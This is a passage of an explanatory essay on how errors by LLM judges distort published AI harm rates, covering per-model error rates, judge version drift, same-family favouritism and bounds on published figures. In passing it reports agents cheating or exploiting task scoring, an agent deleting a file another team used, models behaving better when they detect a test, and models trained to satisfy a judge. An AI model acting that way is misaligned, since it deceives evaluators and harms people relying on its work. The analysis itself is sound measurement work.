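| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with high confidence. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated the lead at three times its true size. The difference between the judge's J on Qwen's answers (0.38) and on Gemma's (0.09) had been a clear warning.

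The warning was much weaker in mathematics. The models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

On the law questions, Mistral Large got the gap between the two models nearly right by coincidence. It put their accuracy at about 72% and 70% when it was really 33% and 31%, but the raw gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6. The judge's J was only about 0.16, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.4 points. The error rates differed, and the difference happened to make up the rest of the gap, so this result is not good evidence that a biased judge is fair for comparisons.

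Fiedler advises measuring the judge on each model before sharing its error rates between models. Sharing is hard to defend if J is low on any model or if the interval for the difference in J excludes zero. If the judge's error rates are shown to be stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can reuse them. Otherwise each model needs its own labels, preferably used with PPI++, and if J is very low the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula. Fiedler treats J and the difference in J as warning signals, not as proof that sharing is safe, and in the mathematics test sharing failed even though both looked fairly favourable. The difference in J can also miss unequal errors, as it does for the two equally vulnerable systems above, where J is 0.6 on both. Comparing sensitivity and the false positive rate separately is safer.

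For rare harms, that check takes a lot of labelling. To rule out the 0.9-point difference in false positive rates that would make models A and B look equal, people would have to label nearly 3,000 harmless responses from each. Checking only flagged responses takes far fewer labels. If people read 300 flagged responses from each model, they will find that about 15% of model A's and 38% of model B's are harmful. Multiplying these figures by the share of each model's responses that the judge flagged gives 0.9% and 1.8%, which restores the correct order with a gap of about five standard errors. The judge could still be missing more harm from one model, but its sensitivity would have to differ more than twofold between the models to reverse the result.

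### Breaks in a trend line

A company that tracks its harm rate over time is comparing its product with an earlier version of itself, and the judge may change in between. Suppose that in July a company moves to a new judge version with a false positive rate of 2% instead of 3%, just as harm rises by half:

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Old version | 3.87% | 4.31% |
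| New version | 2.88% | 3.32% |

The published harm rate would appear to improve from 3.87% to 3.32%, even though each version of the judge on its own shows a rise. Scoring the same data with both versions, before the developer withdraws the old one, would fix this.

If the company can rescore only June, it has to adjust the earlier months to match. Because only the false alarm rate changed here, it should subtract the difference of about one point rather than scale the old figures down. For a month with a true rate of 5%, the old version would have reported 7.35% and the new one 6.40%. Subtraction gives 6.36%, while scaling gives 5.5%. If sensitivity has changed as well, the company needs at least two rescored months with clearly different harm rates to work out the conversion. A new threshold also breaks a series, but anyone who kept the scores can recount the old months without rerunning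 the judge.

Evaluators can't assume they know whether a new version of a judge will be stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the belief that newer judges are stricter by having successive versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma may have become slightly stricter. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each.

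Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have moved together, recalibration is enough. If the items have changed order, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, so the evaluator has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If the scores no longer separate good items from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use the new version. They propose diagnosing the change with about 200 judge calls on items of known quality. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced that to 19%, which would still be far too high for measuring a rare harm.

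A company can also detect unannounced changes to its judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items and has the current judge rescore them regularly. Product changes can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. In tests on ratings of chatbot answers, the method detected a switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs and never misclassified it as a product change. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for one.

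If users start asking about something new and the judge wrongly flags the answers, the fixed items won't reveal the error, and the company will conclude that its product has become more harmful. Li's rule also attributes the alarms to the judge whenever both go off close together, so the company would need a separate check to detect a real deterioration that coincides with a judge update.

### Judges from the same family

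Developers often use their own models as judges, which raises the question of whether judges are more lenient toward models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four. The answers from a judge's own family came from a smaller or larger model, so no judge assessed its own answers.

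Comparing a judge's scores for its own family's answers with its scores for other models' answers confuses favouritism with quality. On that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' scores for the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% when the team accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

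Hiding which model wrote each answer may do little to reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding authorship removed only about 8% of the bias.

Some apparent favouritism has other causes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences when shown its own wrong answer and when shown another model's wrong answer instead. Part of what earlier studies had called self-preference came from the judge's uncertainty. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 underrated its relative Gemma 3 by ten points and overrated Qwen by six.

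The evidence of favouritism is weaker for verdicts about harm than for preferences between answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared models' failure rates under different judges and found no strong sign of favouritism, except perhaps with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with people. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), an apparent preference for related models disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error each judge had to find. These results make a large bias unlikely, but they don't exclude a small one, which could still distort a comparison of rare harms.

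An evaluator can check a judge for favouritism towards a related model by adding a judge unrelated to either model being compared. Suppose the first judge flags 3% of the related model's responses and 6% of the other model's. The related model may be safer. But if the unrelated judge flags 5% and 6%, the difference shrinks from three percentage points to one, and the other two may be due to favouritism. People can then label the related model's responses that only the unrelated judge flagged, to find out whether the first judge missed harm or the unrelated judge raised false alarms.

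## What published safety statistics reveal about their judges

People outside a company usually can't run a second judge on its model's responses or pay for new labels, so they have to interpret a published rate using whatever the publisher discloses about the judge. Even if they know nothing about the judge, they can still work out how much they can conclude from the rate.

### If every flag were a false alarm

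If a model never did anything harmful, the share flagged would equal the judge's false positive rate. A published flag rate could therefore come entirely from false positives, if the judge's false positive rate were that high. The flag rate alone can't rule this out, but that isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

Some recent figures are low enough for this to matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company Gray Swan's tests of AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Attempts to break a model's safeguards succeeded 2.8% of the time in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. One figure in Anthropic's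 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2 is much higher. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice.

| What the figure counts | Reported rate, and the false positive rate that would explain all of it | Negative items the judge must pass without error to rule this out |
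|---|---|---|
| Test awareness, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 6 |
| Successful attacks, Gray Swan's contest | 2.8% | 110 |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 370 |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania, ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The last column assumes randomly sampled items and 95% confidence, and it covers only the extreme case in which false alarms make up the entire rate. Showing that they make up at most a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many items.

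A low flagged share can also be reassuring because it puts an upper limit on the false positive rate, as in the Slovak mass testing. Unless OpenAI corrected its count before publication, its system wrongly flags at most about one message in 2,000. By comparison, the lowest false positive rate in *AICompanionBench* was 3%.

A reader can learn more if the same judge has produced several rates. If its false positive rate is the same for every model, it can't be above the lowest of those rates, p_min. Putting that limit into the Rogan–Gladen correction, along with a sensitivity of 100%, gives the smallest true rate compatible with a reported rate p:

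θ ≥ (p − p_min) / (1 − p_min)

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. With Astra's 0.8% as p_min, the true rate is at least 62.5%, so false alarms can't explain the gap between these two models. In the contest, the hardest model to break was broken in 0.3% of attempts, so at least 2.5% of all attempts really succeeded. The bound is much weaker for test awareness. The lowest rate among earlier Claude models is 32%, so the true rate for Mythos 5.2 could be as low as 16%.

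These bounds fail if the judge makes more false alarms on one model than on another, as judges often do. They also don't account for sampling error in the lowest rate.

### One scenario in 25

Gray Swan's cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that the company runs each variant of a scenario five times. Astra's average of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

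A judge that always misread what happened in one scenario could therefore add 4 percentage points to a model's rate. That is five times Astra's rate and almost all of the 4.1% reported for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus as 1.2% to 7.8%. More runs of the same scenarios would narrow an interval like this, but the judge would repeat its mistake in every run.

The likelihood of such a mistake depends on how each scenario is scored. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A program can check whether the file is gone with almost no risk of a false alarm. It is harder to decide whether an agent reached its goal in a way that undermined that goal, and a language model could easily get this wrong. The tracker covers scoring on separate methodology pages, not on its front page. To correct the rates,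 a reader needs to know which scenarios depend on a judge and how often people checked its verdicts.

Random false alarms are an unlikely explanation for most of the contest's 157,308 successes, which made up 2.8% of its 5.7 million messages. If false alarms had struck messages at random at that rate, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one "success". Many participants probably sent far fewer than 100, but the average was about 1,260, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) had at least one success.

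Repeated false alarms are harder to exclude. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across its contests. If an automated judge decides which attacks succeed, a contestant who finds a harmless response that the judge marks as harmful has a good reason to produce it again.

### An index made of refusals

On 1 December 2026 a company that benchmarks AI models launched a safety index, which Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes. The index draws on five evaluations and combines two rates: R, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and C, the share of harmless requests that it answers. Refusals count for more, so with a weight w above one half,

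index = w·R + (1 − w)·C

A human or automated judge has to decide whether each response is a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge mistakes 3% of refusals for answers and 1% of answers for refusals, and that w is two thirds. A model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would then score 97.7% instead of 100%. Calculating this 2.3-point shortfall, which comes entirely from judge errors, is this index's equivalent of the no-harm calculation.

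A combined score can also hide errors completely. For example, a model that refuses half of harmful requests and answers all harmless ones has an index of 66.7%. If the judge mistakes 10% of answers for refusals, R rises from 50% to 55% and C falls from 100% to 90%, but the index stays at 66.7%. A reader needs both rates for each evaluation to correct it.

The Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Human labels for the harms it covers should be more consistent, which makes any judge's error rates easier to measure.

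The company's testing setup could also lead a judge to make more mistakes on open models than on commercial ones. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. When a developer's filter blocks a request, the error message may make the refusal obvious, whereas a judge has to interpret a refusal written by the model itself.

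### A score of 6 or more

The 43% that Anthropic publishes for Claude Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher for test awareness. An investigator first reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which are tools for examining a model's internal states. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means that the awareness was connected to a specific choice.

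A count like this can be sensitive to small changes in the judge. If 15% of transcripts had scored exactly 6, a judge one point stricter would have put the rate at 28%, below that of any earlier model. The full distribution of scores would show how much the rate depends on the threshold.

Reliable labels are harder to get here than for ordinary harm rates. People can read a response and decide whether it is harmful, but they can't see directly whether a model internally treated a situation as a test, which makes the judge's sensitivity difficult to measure.

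The main complaint in cheema's article is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour. That gap matters for harm rates too, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a misleadingly low harm rate even with a perfect judge.

### OpenAI's rare conversations

OpenAI is unusually frank about how hard it is to measure rare events. It warns that small differences in method can have a large effect on its estimates, and that the estimates may change materially. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system must produce some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations. But the announcement doesn't include the system's precision or recall (sensitivity).

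A reader who knew the judge's precision and sensitivity could multiply the reported rate by the precision to remove false alarms, then divide by the sensitivity to add missed cases.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The next table shows what that figure would mean with different invented values:

| Precision | Sensitivity | After removing false alarms | After adding missed cases |
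|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.135% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.075% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The highest result, 2,700 people in a million, is about seven times the lowest, which is fewer than 400. The correction assumes that OpenAI measured both values on current traffic, that both describe users rather than single messages, and that the 0.15% is a raw count.

The figures for psychosis and mania provide a little evidence about the errors, because OpenAI gives them for both users (0.07%) and messages (0.01%). If the average user sent 20 messages a week and the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of messages at random, about 0.2% of users would have a flagged message. The reported 0.07% is much lower, which suggests that flags cluster in the conversations of fewer people. Real distress would cause such clustering, but so would repeated false flags on a novelist writing a delusional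 character.

The announcement also reports that after the update, undesired responses fell by 65% in conversations about mental health and about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Constant false alarms can't produce a fall, so if the judge's error rates were the same before and after, at least 65–80% of the original rates must have come from responses that were actually undesired.

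That condition is doubtful because OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to measure it. Such training could teach the model to satisfy the judge without writing good responses, as happened when researchers trained small models against WildGuard.

Clinicians provide a more independent check. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. This comparison uses an older model and harder conversations, so the percentages may differ from those in production.

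Noise in the clinicians' labels may also have made the improvement look smaller. The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time. If two raters make random mistakes equally often in both directions and agree 74% of the time, each is wrong about 15% of the time. If they called 50% of the old responses undesirable and 30.5% of the new ones, a fall of 39%, correcting for their mistakes would give 50% and 22%, a fall of 56%. But some of the clinicians' disagreements were surely differences of professional opinion, and this correction doesn't apply to those.

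In automated grading of difficult mental health test conversations, the share of responses graded compliant rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Choosing cases this way can exaggerate progress if a judge helps choose them. Suppose a judge picks out 1,000 of the old model's responses as failures, but 400 are false alarms, and half of those would disappear with a fresh response. Even if all 600 real failures recurred, a new model no better than the old one would appear to fail on only 80% of these cases. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring fresh responses from both models.

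### Counting reports instead of responses

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts describing AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorts them into 14 categories, and the site publishes 3,607 incidents that the model classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The site describes them as reports, not verified events.

If the classifier's confidence were calibrated, at most about 10% of the published labels would be wrong. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the real share could be higher. The cut-off also excludes real incidents that the classifier scored with less confidence. The total can't be turned into a harm rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well without anyone posting about them.

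Labeling errors can distort the smallest categories most. The site lists 15 incidents of hidden backdoors, or 0.4% of the total. A classifier that wrongly added this label to one incident in 240 would produce all of them. Reading all 15 would take a person an afternoon at most and would be a better check than any statistical correction.

Publishers sometimes revise a figure after such a check. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting the task or its scoring, and discounting these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The estimate measures ability rather than harm, but the method resembles multiplying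 a flag rate by precision, and it also leaves the scorer's misses uncorrected.

### What the guidance asks for

Anthropic warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* tells grant applicants to calibrate automated graders against expert labels, report the agreement and read some transcripts by hand. The common problems it lists include missing human validation and models that grade themselves or related models.

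Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union cooperate on evaluation methods through the AAIMES Network. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing the judge's prompt and model version, how extensively people audited its verdicts, and confidence intervals for almost every result. It also warns that using a judge to count refusals can skew the results in one direction.

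*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a companion guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader's bias and calibration. This is the right advice for harm rates, but the guide mainly covers tests of ability and excludes red-team tests, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most harm rates fall into the excluded areas.

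The guide also advises using the same grader for every model, although this doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of its own guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST has also published statistical models that estimate question difficulty and score uncertainty, and has tried them on 22 language models. These statistical models can show how much a result depends on the choice of questions, but if they use only a judge's verdicts, they can't detect a mistake that the judge makes everywhere.

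Reporting a judge's agreement, as Anthropic recommends, doesn't give readers enough information to correct a harm rate. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of a test set that is half harmful, and flags 12% of a model's responses. If all its mistakes on the test set were misses, its sensitivity is 90% and the corrected harm rate is 13.3%. If they were all false alarms, its false positive rate is 10% and the corrected harm rate is 2.2%.

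Adding more agreement statistics may not help. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that for yes/no labels, five popular measures, including Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, nearly always reduce to the same number. In the 24 papers it surveyed, researchers also rarely stated how they handled invalid outputs or cases in which the judge declined to answer. How they handle these cases can change the harm rate. If a judge refuses to score 20 of 1,000 responses because they are dangerous, and correctly flags the 30 harmful ones among the other 980, dropping the unscored responses gives a rate of 3.1% instead of 5%.

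OpenAI's announcement falls far short of the guidance. It reports how often clinicians agreed with each other, but not how often its automated system agreed with them. *ScopeBench* includes a separate audit of flagged and unflagged records, which comes much closer to what a reader needs.

### Reasons to publish the raw rate

A raw rate is simple, and anyone with the same judge and responses can reproduce it. A corrected rate depends on a labelled sample, and with few labels it may be less accurate than the raw rate, or even negative. These are good reasons to publish the raw rate, but not to omit the corrected one, and *ScopeBench* reports both.

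Privacy makes labels hard to collect, because someone has to read the conversations. But once people have read them, publishing how many of the judge's verdicts were right and wrong reveals nothing about any user. A company can therefore cite privacy as a reason for a small sample, but hardly for withholding the results.

Some figures take much longer to check than others. At ten minutes each, reading 370 harmless agent runs takes about 60 hours. At one minute each, reading 30,000 messages takes 500 hours, and experts on suicide or psychosis are expensive. Measuring precision takes far fewer hours. Reading 500 flagged messages takes little more than eight hours, and would show what share of OpenAI's 0.05% was flagged correctly.

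Companies also want a stable series. A new labelled sample moves every corrected figure a little, which can look like a change in harm. A company could leave its main series uncorrected, as Pinterest does, and print the latest error rates beside it.

Security is the best reason for withholding details of an evaluation. The AAIMES Network accepts that evaluators should share dangerous test material and methods of attack only with trusted bodies. A judge's full prompt may deserve similar treatment, since a developer could train a model to satisfy it. The judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are much less useful to anyone who wants to cheat. For rare harms, correcting for the judge's errors will usually lower the published rate, so developers often stand to gain from disclosing both figures.

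### What a reader needs

To correct a published harm rate, a reader needs:

- the number of items judged and the number flagged, with the unit of counting, the threshold and any items left unscored;
- the judge's model version and the definition of harm it applied;
- four counts from the labelled sample (harmful and harmless items, flagged and unflagged), given separately for each model or attack in a comparison;
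- how the evaluator chose the labelled items, including whether flagged ones had a higher chance of selection;
- who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed, and whether they could see the judge's verdict;
- any change of judge during the period, and any use of the same judge in training;
- whether the published rate is already corrected, and by what method.
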